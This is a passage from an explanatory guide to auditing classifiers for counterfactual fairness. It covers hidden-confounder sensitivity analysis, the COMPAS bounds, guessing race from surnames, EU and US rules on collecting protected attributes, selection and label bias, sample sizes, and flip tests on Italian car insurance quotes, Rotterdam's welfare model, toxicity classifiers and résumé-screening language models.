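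An auditor can then find the correlation at which unfairness becomes unacceptable and ask experts whether a correlation that strong is plausible. When several pairs of error terms may be correlated, Kilbertus and colleagues use a separate optimisation method, because setting every correlation to its maximum is not always mathematically possible and may not be the worst case.

On the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, changed gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight error in the model caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the last. The curve was similar in a second test, which used three measures of satisfaction to predict the health of staff in Britain's National Health Service, with race as the protected attribute.

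In both tests, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one with race as an input and one without. The comparison is uneven, though, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness as the distance from the fair predictor's output, not as the change when a student's race changes.

The curve may be flat because the equations are linear. In a linear model where nothing causes race, changing race shifts grades and LSAT scores by the average gaps between the groups, whatever the correlation between the error terms. Models A and B then give the same counterfactual record, and unfairness is zero at every p apart from fitting error. This kind of hidden cause can matter only if the equations are nonlinear. The hidden cause in the loan example is more damaging because it affects the protected attribute itself.

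*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) covers that case. Its example is predicting prison sentences, where unrecorded factors such as birthplace and family background may be associated with race and also affect the sentence. A parameter Γ limits how much the hidden factor's distribution among members of a group may differ from what it would be if group membership were assigned from outside. At Γ = 1 there is no hidden common cause, and the intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious effects widen as Γ grows. Schröder and colleagues suggest setting Γ from subject knowledge or from the data, but the data cannot determine its true value.

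### Bounding effects in COMPAS

Rho and colleagues search for models that fit the data and report the range of effects these models imply, without asking the auditor to choose the strength of a hidden cause. Their method works on categorical data.

1. Run a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, and discard any graphs that conflict with background knowledge.
2. Give each hidden variable a limited number of states. Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number is enough to reproduce any such dataset together with the effect of interest. For four yes-or-no variables linked by hidden causes, 17 states are enough.
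3. Draw a random model, consisting of equations and a distribution for the hidden variables, that fits the data. Calculate the effect it implies.
4. Repeat thousands of times and drop the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results.

For the two coins described earlier, such a procedure could draw models that imply very different switch rates, so the interval would be wide. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

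Rho and colleagues then applied the method to the COMPAS score itself, counting scores above 5 out of 10 as high. They kept 4,000 draws for each attribute. The table gives the effects on the probability of a high score, in percentage points. The direct effect of age is reversed so that all the effects in a row run in the same direction. In each model, the three effects add up to the gap between the groups.

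| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American rather than any other race | 0 (no path) | 0 (no path) | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Over 30 rather than under 30 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Male rather than female | 0 (no path) | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

Three intervals exclude zero: the spurious effect for race, and the direct and indirect effects for age. The race interval adds little to a comparison of group rates, although it looks the most precise. The chosen graph has no path from race to the score, so the entire gap must be spurious, and the interval is just an estimate of that gap. Rho and colleagues' conclusion that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race also follows from the missing path alone. Their own introductory example has an arrow from race to prior record, because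 judges may treat the same act more strictly depending on race, and adding that arrow here could reverse the conclusion.

Valério and colleagues did allow race to affect prior record and ruled out hidden common causes. They found that more than a quarter of the relevant predictions would switch. The results of the two studies are not directly comparable, because Valério and colleagues audited their own classifiers rather than the COMPAS score. The studies also explain the racial differences in the Broward County records in opposite ways, and whether an audit finds counterfactual unfairness depends largely on which explanation it uses.

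Rho and colleagues still regard the spurious effect as unfair. For example, a scoring program might infer where a defendant lives and use that information in a way that disadvantages Black defendants. Counterfactual fairness would not detect this if neighbourhood is associated with race but not caused by it.

The results for age are less certain than they appear in the table. Elsewhere in the paper, the interval for the direct effect of being older is −23.5 to 0.1, which just includes zero, and the indirect effect could be positive or negative. Another interval for the direct effect, estimated for defendants of all ages, is −0.4 to 9.8, which is mostly above zero rather than below it.

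### What an interval containing zero means

Both of the intervals that Rho and colleagues estimated for sex contain zero, and they call the result inconclusive. An auditor should not report it as a finding of fairness, because the indirect effect could be zero but could also raise a man's chance of a high score by 16.6 points. In Su and colleagues' simulation, an interval contained zero even though the true effect was 21 points.

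An average effect near zero can also result from individual effects that cancel out. Rho and colleagues estimated how the chance of a high score would change if women with particular records had been men. It would rise by 8 to 47 points for a woman who was charged with a misdemeanour and had at most two prior offences, and fall by 2 to 41 points for a woman who was charged with a felony and had more than two. Neither interval contains zero, so on these estimates the score is counterfactually unfair to both women, even though the average effect of sex could be zero.

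The interval is more useful if the auditor decides beforehand how large an effect to tolerate. If the tolerance is 20 points in either direction, the indirect effect of sex passes because the whole interval lies within it. If the tolerance is 5 points, the result is inconclusive. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) gives an example of a clear failure, in which the limit is 0.05 and the lower end of the interval is still about 0.21 with the strongest hidden cause tested. An even stronger hidden cause could change that result.

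Rho and colleagues' 95% intervals contain the effects given by 95% of the models they drew. Where different models fit the data equally well, this share depends on how the procedure draws them. An auditor who wants something closer to the worst case can use the full range from the lowest to the highest result.

More records reduce the uncertainty from a small sample, but they don't remove the uncertainty from hidden causes. In the loan example, the lender could collect a million more files and still not know whether the immigrant earning 35,000 would have earned 40,000 or 45,000 as a local. Recording each applicant's region of origin would help much more, because an auditor could then compare immigrants and locals from the same region.

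## Missing attributes, selective records and small groups

Many lenders don't record even the protected attribute, often because the law forbids them to ask about it. An auditor then can't tell which counterfactual record to compute for an applicant. Wang and colleagues note that measures like the switch rate can't be applied directly when this information is incomplete. The lender in the loan example couldn't apply its repaired rule either, since the rule requires each applicant's sex.

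### Guessing the attribute from a name and address

American auditors who lack data on race often estimate it from surname and address, using census tables:

P(group | surname, address) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(address | group)

For each group, the auditor multiplies the share of people with that surname who belong to the group by the share of the group's members who live in that neighbourhood. The auditor then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across the groups.

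Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40% to group C, and members of B are twice as likely as members of C to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant belongs to B rather than C are then 0.6 × 2 to 0.4 × 1, or 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance. An auditor who labels everyone with this surname and neighbourhood as B will mislabel about a quarter of them. Even that figure assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, and that loan applicants resemble the residents in the census.

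The error rate of guessing race or ethnicity from surname and address varies by group and neighbourhood. In the United States, surnames identify Hispanic and many Asian Americans fairly well, but Black and white Americans share many surnames. Guesses about them therefore rely heavily on the address, which is little help in a mixed neighbourhood. An auditor has to measure the error rate on applicants whose group is known.

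Even a fairly small rate of labelling errors can change the estimated gap between groups. In the loan example, women earn 40 on average and men earn 50 (in thousands). Suppose a program guesses sex from first names, the groups are the same size, and 10% of the labels in each are wrong. The people labelled as women then earn 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 50 = 41 on average and those labelled as men earn 49, so the estimated gap is 8 instead of 10.

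The woman who earns 35 would therefore appear to have earned 43 as a man, when the correct figure is 45. Because 43 is below the threshold of 44, it would seem that the lender would have refused her anyway. Any error rate above 5% would reverse the verdict on her complaint. Among people labelled as refused women, 58% would appear to gain approval as men, while the true share among refused women is 71%.

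An auditor who knows the error rates can undo this, because

estimated gap = (1 − p − q) × true gap,

where p is the share of people labelled as women who are men, and q is the share of people labelled as men who are women. Here the auditor divides 8 by 0.8 and recovers 10. Asking a small random sample of applicants for their sex would be enough to estimate p and q, if the law allows it.

The correction assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to income, which is doubtful when the guess depends on an address. In the version of the example with immigrants and locals, incomes are spread evenly over 30 to 50 and 40 to 60 respectively, so the true gap is 10. Suppose the program mislabels the highest-earning tenth of immigrants, who live in expensive neighbourhoods, and the lowest-earning tenth of locals. The estimated gap is then 11.6, and dividing by 0.8 increases the error by raising the estimate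 to 14.5. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that a weak or incorrect proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is.

Some researchers choose a different attribute that they can observe. Wang and colleagues cite Gender Shades, which studied facial analysis software and grouped faces by skin type because racial labels vary with time and place. They suggest that dialect may matter most for software that detects abusive comments. These choices are sensible when the software responds directly to skin type or dialect, but a legal complaint may still be about race.

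Other methods don't need a protected attribute. They look for the people for whom the classifier performs worst and train it to perform better for them. Wang and colleagues point out that this group may consist mainly of people the classifier misclassified, rather than members of a disadvantaged community. These methods also can't estimate what would have happened to a woman if she had been a man.

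### European rules on recording the attribute

*Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) reports that most methods for reducing bias need the protected attribute, but that organisations often don't collect it because of legal concerns or misconceptions. The rules on collecting it vary by attribute and country.

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. According to the notes to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a*, these categories are data on race and ethnicity, political views, religion and other beliefs, union membership, genetics, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify people. Sex and age are not on the list. A European lender therefore needs only an ordinary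 legal basis to use data on sex when auditing its decisions, but it also needs an exception to use data on race.

The EU widened one such exception in July 2026. The AI Act had already let providers, the companies that develop AI systems, process special categories to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. It took effect on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from an association of privacy professionals. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

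- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- It strictly controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
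- It records why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

Read literally, the fourth condition would stop a bank from giving applicants' race to an outside auditor. Under the fifth, a bank that retrains its classifier every year may have to collect the data again for each audit. Article 4a removes an obstacle for newly covered organisations that want to look for bias, but it doesn't require them to do so. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026.

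An organisation allowed to record an attribute for an audit may still be barred from using it in decisions. Waller and colleagues write that the UK's Equality Act makes it unlawful, except in special cases, to change an outcome because of a protected attribute. The repaired lender does this by requiring 49 of men and 39 of women.

### American credit rules and the changes of 2026

The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of a federal manual for bank examiners, states that American creditors may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies. They may collect the information when the law requires it for monitoring, as with many home loans, or as part of a self-test. An application form may also offer an optional title such as Ms or Mr. Creditors may not consider any of these attributes in their decisions,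 but a statistically sound credit score may use age if it doesn't count being elderly against an applicant.

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended its detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) provides that the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. Disparate impact was the most promising federal claim against the original lender, because that lender looks only at income and never sees an applicant's sex.

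The dispute is about how to read the statute. The Bureau argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that led the Supreme Court to allow such claims under other laws. The earlier rule relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, one of which said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a creditor's practices. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says that 50 years of consistent authority contradict the Bureau's reading.

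The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and at least two lawsuits challenge it. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Rouzer wrote for the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent the plaintiffs. The rule doesn't affect the Fair Housing Act or state laws, so disparate impact remains a risk for many mortgage lenders, according to *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) on the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The rule mainly affects credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit.

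The amendments keep the ban on asking but remove one of its exceptions. Under the old rule, a lender running a special programme for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit could ask about race or sex to decide who was eligible. The CFPB's summary of the changes, *12 CFR Part 1002*, says that creditors may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who can join such a programme.

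Another rule, from May 2026, reduces the data that lenders must report on loans to small businesses. It drops the finer categories of race and ethnicity, along with prices and the reasons for refusals. Lenders must comply from 1 January 2028. An auditor using these reports will be able to compare broad racial groups but not the smaller groups within them, and won't see why a lender refused a loan.

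### Records of people selected earlier

Even complete records can mislead if they cover only people who passed an earlier selection. Suppose three women with incomes of 30, 40 and 50 and three men with incomes of 40, 50 and 60 applied for loans, and the lender kept records only of the applicants it approved. The table shows what an auditor would find in those records under different past approval rules.

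| Past rule | Women on record | Men on record | Gap in average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 30, 40, 50 | 40, 50, 60 | 10 |
| At least 50 for both sexes | 50 | 50, 60 | 5 |
| At least 50 for women, 40 for men | 50 | 40, 50, 60 | 0 |

In the last row, the lender's open discrimination removed the evidence of the pay gap from the records. An auditor who fitted the income equation to these records would conclude that sex has no effect on income. By that equation, the woman earning 35 would also have earned 35 as a man, so the lender's current rule would pass. But the second row shows that a past lender can distort the records even without treating men and women differently.

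Selection also violates an assumption behind much of the theory, that the background variable U is independent of the protected attribute. The three women have U values of −10, 0 and 10, and so do the three men, so U is unrelated to sex. But under the last rule, the only woman on record has U = 10, while the men on record average 0. Among approved applicants, being a woman is therefore associated with a high U, although neither causes the other. Methods that assume independence no longer apply to these records.

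The simplest remedy is to keep the files of refused applicants and fit the income equation to everyone who applied. This still leaves out people who never applied, perhaps because they expected a refusal or because no bank advertised where they live. If low-earning women were less likely than low-earning men to apply, the income gap among applicants would again be too small.

If the refused applicants' files are gone but the past approval probabilities are known, an auditor can reweight the remaining records. Say 100 women applied at each of the three incomes, and the lender approved a quarter of those earning 30 or 40 and all of those earning 50. The records contain 25, 25 and 100 women, with an average income of 45. Counting each woman in the first two groups four times restores the true average of 40. This assumes that approval depended only on recorded features and that every applicant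 had some chance of approval. Under the rule in the last row of the table, women earning 30 or 40 had no chance, so the records contain none of them to reweight.

Old application files don't solve the problem for repayment, because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The original lender approves 30% of women. If 90% of those repay, 27% of all female applicants are known to be good borrowers. The 70% who were refused could all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the repayment rate for all female applicants could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. For men, with 80% approved and the same repayment rate among those approved, the range is 72% to 92%.

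A lender can narrow these ranges by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar files. That assumption fails if loan officers rejected people for reasons they didn't write down. The lender could instead approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. This needs much weaker assumptions, but it costs the lender money, and some of the borrowers will end up with debts they can't repay.

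### Outcomes that measure something else

A classifier learns to predict whatever the records count as the outcome. In the Broward County data on COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, a defendant counts as a reoffender if arrested again within two years, so crimes that the police never connect to anyone don't count.

Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups commit an offence. The police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily and arrest half of its offenders, but only a quarter of the other's. The records then show arrest rates of 10% and 5%. A classifier that predicts these rates perfectly rates the first group as twice as risky as the second, and it appears accurate when tested against the same records.

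Counterfactual fairness can remove the part of this error that comes from race, if the causal model correctly describes how race affects arrests. If the groups were the same size and people did not differ in any other way, the fair predictor would give everyone a risk of 7.5%. But that is still the risk of arrest. If the police also arrest people more often near a busy station, whatever their race, those people's scores stay too high.

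An auditor who knew the detection rates could correct the labels by dividing each group's arrest rate by its detection rate, which gives 20% for both groups (10% / 0.5 and 5% / 0.25). But the same arrest records would result if the groups offended at rates of 20% and 10% and the police caught half of the offenders in each. The auditor can't tell from arrest data alone which explanation is right. Surveys that ask people about crimes they have committed or suffered offer some outside evidence, but only if both groups answer with about equal honesty.

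Another possibility is to choose an outcome that depends less on police decisions, such as violent crimes that victims report. This assumes that victims in both groups are equally willing to call the police. It also changes what the classifier predicts, and a court deciding on bail may care about offences that the new outcome leaves out.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose an auditor has correct labels, finds a switch rate of 20% in a random sample, and wants to know the rate among all applicants. The usual 95% confidence interval is

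s ± 1.96 · √(s(1 − s) / n),

where s is the measured rate and n the number of people. With 50 people the interval runs from 9% to 31%, and with 5,000 from 18.9% to 21.1%. A hundred times as many people make it only ten times narrower.

The formula fails when nobody's decision changes, because it then gives an interval of zero width. If none of 50 people's decisions change, an exact calculation still gives an upper limit of 5.8% for the true rate, with 95% confidence.

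These intervals also treat the counterfactual records as correct, although the auditor estimates the income gap from a sample too. The last column of the table gives the 95% interval for what the woman earning 35 would have earned as a man, assuming the fixed-shift equation and equal numbers of women and men.

| People in each group | Switch rate, if 20% measured | Highest plausible rate, if nobody switches | Her income as a man |
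|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9–31% | 5.8% | 42.7–47.3 |
| 500 | 16.5–23.5% | 0.6% | 44.3–45.7 |
| 5,000 | 18.9–21.1% | 0.06% | 44.8–45.2 |

With 50 people in each group, the threshold of 44 lies inside the interval, so the auditor can't say whether the lender would have approved her.

Testing for intersectional discrimination requires combining attributes, which makes the groups even smaller. If a lender sorts 10,000 applicants by two sexes, six racial groups and five age bands, the 60 resulting groups average 167 people each. If one racial group makes up 1% of applicants and its members are spread evenly over sexes and age bands, each of its combinations contains only 10 people. If two of those 10 would switch, an exact 95% confidence interval for the share who would switch runs from about 3% to 56%.

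An auditor who tests all 60 combinations at the usual 5% level should also expect about three false alarms, even if the lender treats every group fairly. A stricter level for each test reduces the false alarms but makes real discrimination in a small group harder to detect. Many tools don't attempt such comparisons. Waller and colleagues observe that common group metrics handle only a single attribute with two values, which excludes age and most classifications of race.

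Merging groups gives narrower intervals but can hide differences. If two equally large groups have switch rates of 5% and 35%, the merged group has a rate of 20%, which describes neither group. An auditor can instead keep the groups separate and borrow information across them, for example by estimating one effect of sex and one of race from all the data and adding the two. Suppose being a woman lowers income by 10 and belonging to a minority lowers it by 6. This additive model predicts a loss of 16 for minority women. If they actually lose 22, the model misses the extra 6, which is the harm specific to minority women that the auditor was looking for.

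Pooling several years of applications avoids that assumption, but it requires the classifier and the applicants to have stayed much the same over those years. A lender that retrains its model every year can't count on either.

### People without counterparts

More records don't help when one group has nobody in a comparable position. Suppose the lender's file includes occupation, and all 300 midwives in it are women. An auditor wants to know what a midwife earning 35 would have earned as a man. One equation gives 40 and another gives 45. Both fit the records equally well, because they differ only in what they predict for male midwives, and the file contains none. The lender would refuse the male midwife at 40 and approve him at 45.

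Researchers call this a lack of overlap. It's easy to miss because a regression will still produce an answer by extending the pattern from other jobs. A search for the 15 nearest men will also return 15 men, however different they are, unless the auditor sets a maximum distance.

Grouping midwives with nurses would supply some male counterparts, but it assumes that sex affects pay equally in the two jobs. A midwife's occupation may also have depended on her sex, so her fully adjusted comparator need not be a midwife. The auditor then needs an equation for which job she would have had as a man, and that equation may be harder to defend than one for her pay.

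The auditor can also leave out people without counterparts and report how many there were. Suppose 20% of refused women have no counterpart, and half of the others would have been approved as men. The rate for all refused women is then between 40% and 60%, depending on how many of the women left out would have been approved. An auditor who reports only the 50% assumes that these women resemble the rest, even though they were left out because the records contained nobody comparable.

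## Testing classifiers that are already in use

An auditor with good records and enough people in each group could calculate a switch rate for a classifier already in use. Alvarez and Ruggieri noted that hardly anyone outside universities does this. Mahajan gives several reasons: causal measures are harder to compute than group rates, each tends to need its own software, and people disagree about the causal graph.

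Computing time is the smallest of these problems. Mahajan's library takes about ten seconds to test one person for counterfactual fairness, or one second with parallel processing. At the faster rate, testing 100,000 loan applications would take about 28 hours, which is acceptable for a yearly audit. Getting agreement on a causal graph is much harder, so auditors usually run a simpler test.

### What an attribute flip detects

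The simpler test is the attribute flip, which changes only the recorded protected attribute. A classifier f passes if

f(s, x) = f(s′, x) for every record x and every pair of values s and s′,

where s is the protected attribute and x stands for the other features. This is fairness through unawareness in a form that an outsider can check.

Flipping the protected attribute and checking whether the prediction changes can detect direct use of the attribute, but not discrimination through proxies. Any company can therefore make its classifier pass this test by deleting the attribute's column from the data.

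The flip is useful because anyone who can submit an application twice can try it, without a causal model or access to the program's code.

### Car insurance quotes in Italy

Italian car insurance suits this test because the rules prohibit direct use of certain attributes and little else. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not use gender to set premiums. Birthplace became an issue when a Tunisian citizen who had lived in Italy since 1992 sued over a 30% surcharge. In 2014 the insurance regulator asked companies to stop taking country of birth into account. Insurers may still ask for gender and birthplace, and they may charge more for a large engine even though men tend to drive more powerful cars.

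For *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021) invented 2,160 drivers and collected 19,608 quotes for them from a comparison website in July 2020. The drivers covered nearly every combination of two genders, six birthplaces, and several ages, cities, cars, mileages and claims histories.

Prices can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the driver, such as an insurer's update or an experiment on the website. To limit this, the researchers submitted all twelve combinations of gender and birthplace for an otherwise identical driver in one batch, in random order. At the end of a batch they repeated its first query. Any difference between those two identical queries is noise, and a flip has to produce larger or more frequent differences to count as evidence. (Because of a design mistake, they made these repeats in only 71 of the 180 batches.)

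In *Testing software for non-discrimination*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025) repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries. They added education, marital status and profession, and changed the foreign birthplaces. The website blocked their automated queries, so they entered some by hand and dropped several values from the original design, including age 18.

The table uses the average of the five cheapest quotes for each driver. "Same price" means a difference of less than about €5.

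| Change to the driver | Median difference, 2020 | Same price, 2020 | Median difference, 2024 | Same price, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome, not Milan | €7 | 5% | €2 | 71% |
| Born in Naples, not Milan | €53 | 6% | €113 | 4% |
| Born in Romania, not Milan | €39 | 9% | not tested | not tested |
| Born in Ghana, not Milan | €84 | 5% | not tested | not tested |
| Born in Laos, not Milan | €78 | 6% | not tested | not tested |
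| Born in Morocco, not Milan | not tested | not tested | €252 | 0% |
| Born in China, not Milan | not tested | not tested | €128 | 4% |
| Woman, not man | €0 | 39% | €0 | 78% |
| None (repeated query) | €0 | 89% | €0 | 98% |

Birthplace clearly affected prices in both years. In the most extreme cases in 2020, a driver born in Laos paid €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. Official statistics counted only 69 Laotian citizens in Italy, so insurers can hardly have estimated their accident risk from claims. Fabris and colleagues suspect that someone chose the surcharge, perhaps without meaning to.

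The gender result shows why an auditor should look beyond the average. Women and men paid about the same overall in 2020, but changing gender usually changed the quote. The middle 90% of differences ranged from €173 in the woman's favour to €187 in the man's. Part of this variation came from missing offers. In the pairs where the woman's cheapest quote exceeded the man's by the most, the company offering his cheapest quote was missing from her results 84% of the time.

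Flipping an attribute on a comparison website therefore tests the website and the insurers together. To separate them, Fabris and colleagues collected 288 quotes directly from one company's site, where gender and birthplace again affected the price. They also found that four of the nine companies seemed to use neither attribute, which makes it hard to argue that an insurer needs them.

The two audits do not establish a trend. The later one used a different mix of drivers, and although the median surcharge for drivers born in Naples doubled in the table, the surcharge on the cheapest quote rose only from €27 to €29. The later paper's text also misstates the average surcharge for drivers born in Morocco as €200, which is the figure for China in its results table. That table gives €371 for Morocco.

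Rondina and colleagues found that drivers with no qualifications paid a median of €99 more than drivers with a master's degree. They suggest that education may be a proxy for age. This seems doubtful, because the form already asks for age and their comparison held it fixed.

Neither audit measures counterfactual fairness. The birthplace comparison keeps the driver's city of residence the same, but someone born in Milan instead of Naples would often live in a different city too. Residents of Naples paid a median of €278 more than residents of Milan in 2024, so changing everything that birthplace affects, including residence, could produce a much larger difference than changing birthplace alone did.

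### An applicant who changed her date of birth

An applicant for a tutoring job ran this kind of test on her own. According to the trade publication HR Dive, she applied to the online education company iTutorGroup with her real date of birth, and the system rejected her immediately. About a day later she applied with a more recent date of birth and otherwise the same information, and the company offered her an interview.

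The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, alleging that its software automatically rejected female applicants aged 55 or older and male applicants aged 60 or older. The company denied the allegations but paid $365,000 to settle the case, which covered more than 200 rejected applicants. The law firm Seyfarth points out that the complaint described only a rule that compared dates of birth with a cut-off, although many reports called this a case about artificial intelligence.

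One pair of applications was persuasive here because everything else was identical and the first rejection was immediate. When decisions vary from day to day, as insurance quotes do, an auditor also needs to repeat the queries.

A flip can also easily miss discrimination if the auditor tests the wrong people. Under the alleged rule, changing an applicant's sex would alter the decision only between the ages of 55 and 59, so an auditor who flipped the sex of a thousand applicants in their thirties would see no decisions change.

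Under the settlement, the company may not ask for a date of birth before making a job offer, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. This stops the alleged rule from working, but it also prevents the next applicant from testing the program by changing the date of birth. If a program estimated age from graduation year instead, that test could not detect it, because the application would no longer include a date of birth to change.

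### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Flips are more informative when the auditor has the model itself. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a classifier to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. It combined 315 inputs in 500 decision trees and produced a risk score from 0 to 1. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, analyzed the model in a project with the magazine *WIRED*.

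*Suspicion Machines Methodology* describes how Braun, Constantaras and colleagues tested a model from Rotterdam. The city gave them the model and its code but refused to release the training data. They then found real records in the source code of a web page of charts that the city had sent them. They made two copies of these records, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and ran the model on both. They counted a score as high if it would fall in the top tenth of scores for the original records.

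Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high score. Roughly 9% of the male copy and 11.3% of the female copy got one, which is 0.90 and 1.13 times the expected 10%. The difference implies that changing sex altered the outcome for at least 2.3% of people. The total could be higher, because some people may have had a high score only as men.

Changing only the recorded sex from male to female raised the average score by almost 0.02, while women's actual scores averaged only 0.01 higher than men's. Women's other characteristics must have lowered their scores, hiding part of this direct effect. In a synthetic version of the data, men were slightly more likely to get a high score overall, so comparing group rates would have given the wrong direction for the effect. Changing someone from male to female still raised the score.

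The pattern was reversed for parents, who got high scores almost 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the records. When Braun and colleagues changed only the number of children, the figure for parents with one child was 1.09. Most of the disparity came from features associated with being a parent, such as having had a long relationship.

The model did not receive ethnicity, so Braun and colleagues could not change it directly. They instead changed the variables that record how well someone speaks Dutch, which they considered the strongest proxy for ethnicity in the data. People were 2.22 times as likely to get a high score when these variables were set to poor Dutch as when they were set to good Dutch. Changing a group of related features comes closer to a counterfactual record than changing a single field, but they chose the features and values by hand. The result measures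 the effect of recorded language skills rather than ethnicity, since a Dutch-born person with poor literacy could have the same record.

### Records of people who do not exist

Changing one field in a record can produce a combination of traits that is impossible or very rare. Braun and colleagues warn that some of their altered records may describe, for example, someone over 60 with a young child. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* raises the same problem for credit, where changing someone's race but not their segregated ZIP code can produce a combination that hardly occurs in the population.

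When a counterfactual record resembles no one in the training data, its score depends on how the algorithm extrapolates from other records. A second model that is equally accurate on real people might score it very differently. The Rotterdam records included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Setting everyone's age to 25 would therefore test the model mostly where it had very little data.

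Test records with combinations of values that don't occur in the data can distort an estimate of how many real people a program treats differently because of their sex. They can still show whether the program uses sex at all, because any record that gets a different answer when only its sex is changed proves that it does. An auditor can limit the distortion by reporting the changed answers separately for combinations that occur in the data and those that don't.

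Comparing each person with a real counterpart from the other group avoids inventing people whose combinations of attributes could not occur, but it introduces the problems of nearest-neighbour and transport methods. In particular, the counterpart usually differs in more than the protected attribute.

### Swapping words in text

A comment or a résumé has no column for race or sex, so there is nothing to flip directly. Auditors change the words that signal a group. In 2019 Sahaj Garg and colleagues at Google did this with classifiers that score online comments for toxicity. One gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. They proposed that a text x and each version x′ with another identity word should satisfy

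|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate. They called this counterfactual token fairness, a token being a word or part of a word. There is no causal model in the formula, so it is an attribute flip for text.

The easiest repair is to replace every identity word with the same placeholder. The classifier then passes the test perfectly, just as a lender does after deleting the sex column, but it may still respond to dialect or to topics that one group discusses more. Another repair, which is mostly manual work for text, is to add altered copies of the training texts. In *Prediction Sensitivity*, Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022) give the example of a dataset in which most sentences about nurses describe women. Adding a matching sentence about a male nurse for each of these makes the classifier less likely to associate nursing with women.

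Some swaps should change a classifier's output. An insult that relies on a stereotype about one group can become harmless nonsense when it names another. Changing "she" to "he" in "She is pregnant and has chest pain" should change which conditions a medical classifier considers. Garg and colleagues treated such pairs separately. Someone must therefore decide which pairs should get the same score, a judgment similar to deciding which causal routes are fair.

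### Names on résumés

Language models that screen job applicants have become a common target for name swaps. The auditor writes a résumé, changes the name at the top, and compares the scores. Studies of this kind have reached opposite conclusions:

- Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan reported in 2024 that models which rank résumés by their similarity to a job description favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests, and women's names in only 11%.
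- Jiafu An and colleagues gave about 361,000 invented résumés to five chatbot models in a study from 2025. The models scored women higher than similar men, but scored Black men lower than similar white men. The differences amounted to about 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired.
- Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, also in 2025, found gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The gaps appeared after they added realistic details to the instructions, such as a company's name and a description of its culture.

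These figures measure different things. The 85% is the share of tests in which one group came out ahead, so it could result from many small differences. The other two figures are differences in the chance of a favourable decision. The models and instructions also differ, and Karvonen and Marks's result suggests that the instructions alone can create a gap. An employer can't assume that any of these figures applies to its own system, and would have to repeat the test with its own model, job descriptions and instructions.

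Names used to signal race can also signal age and class. First names go in and out of fashion, so a name popular in the 1950s suggests an older applicant, and some names are more common among children of well-educated parents. If the names chosen for one racial group suggest older or poorer applicants than the names for another, a tester can't tell which signal changed the score.

A small set of names can also make the effect of one name look like a mild bias against a whole group. Suppose an auditor uses four names for each group. Three names in the second group score the same as those in the first, and one scores 8 points lower. The average gap is 2 points, all of it due to one name. Sending a thousand résumés under each name would measure that gap more precisely, but it would still come from one name. The auditor needs more names, matched as closely as possible for age and social class,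 and should report how much the results vary between them.

Even if names signaled an attribute perfectly, swapping them would measure only the effect of the perceived attribute, because the applicant's college, clubs and employment gaps would stay the same.

### Monitoring every decision

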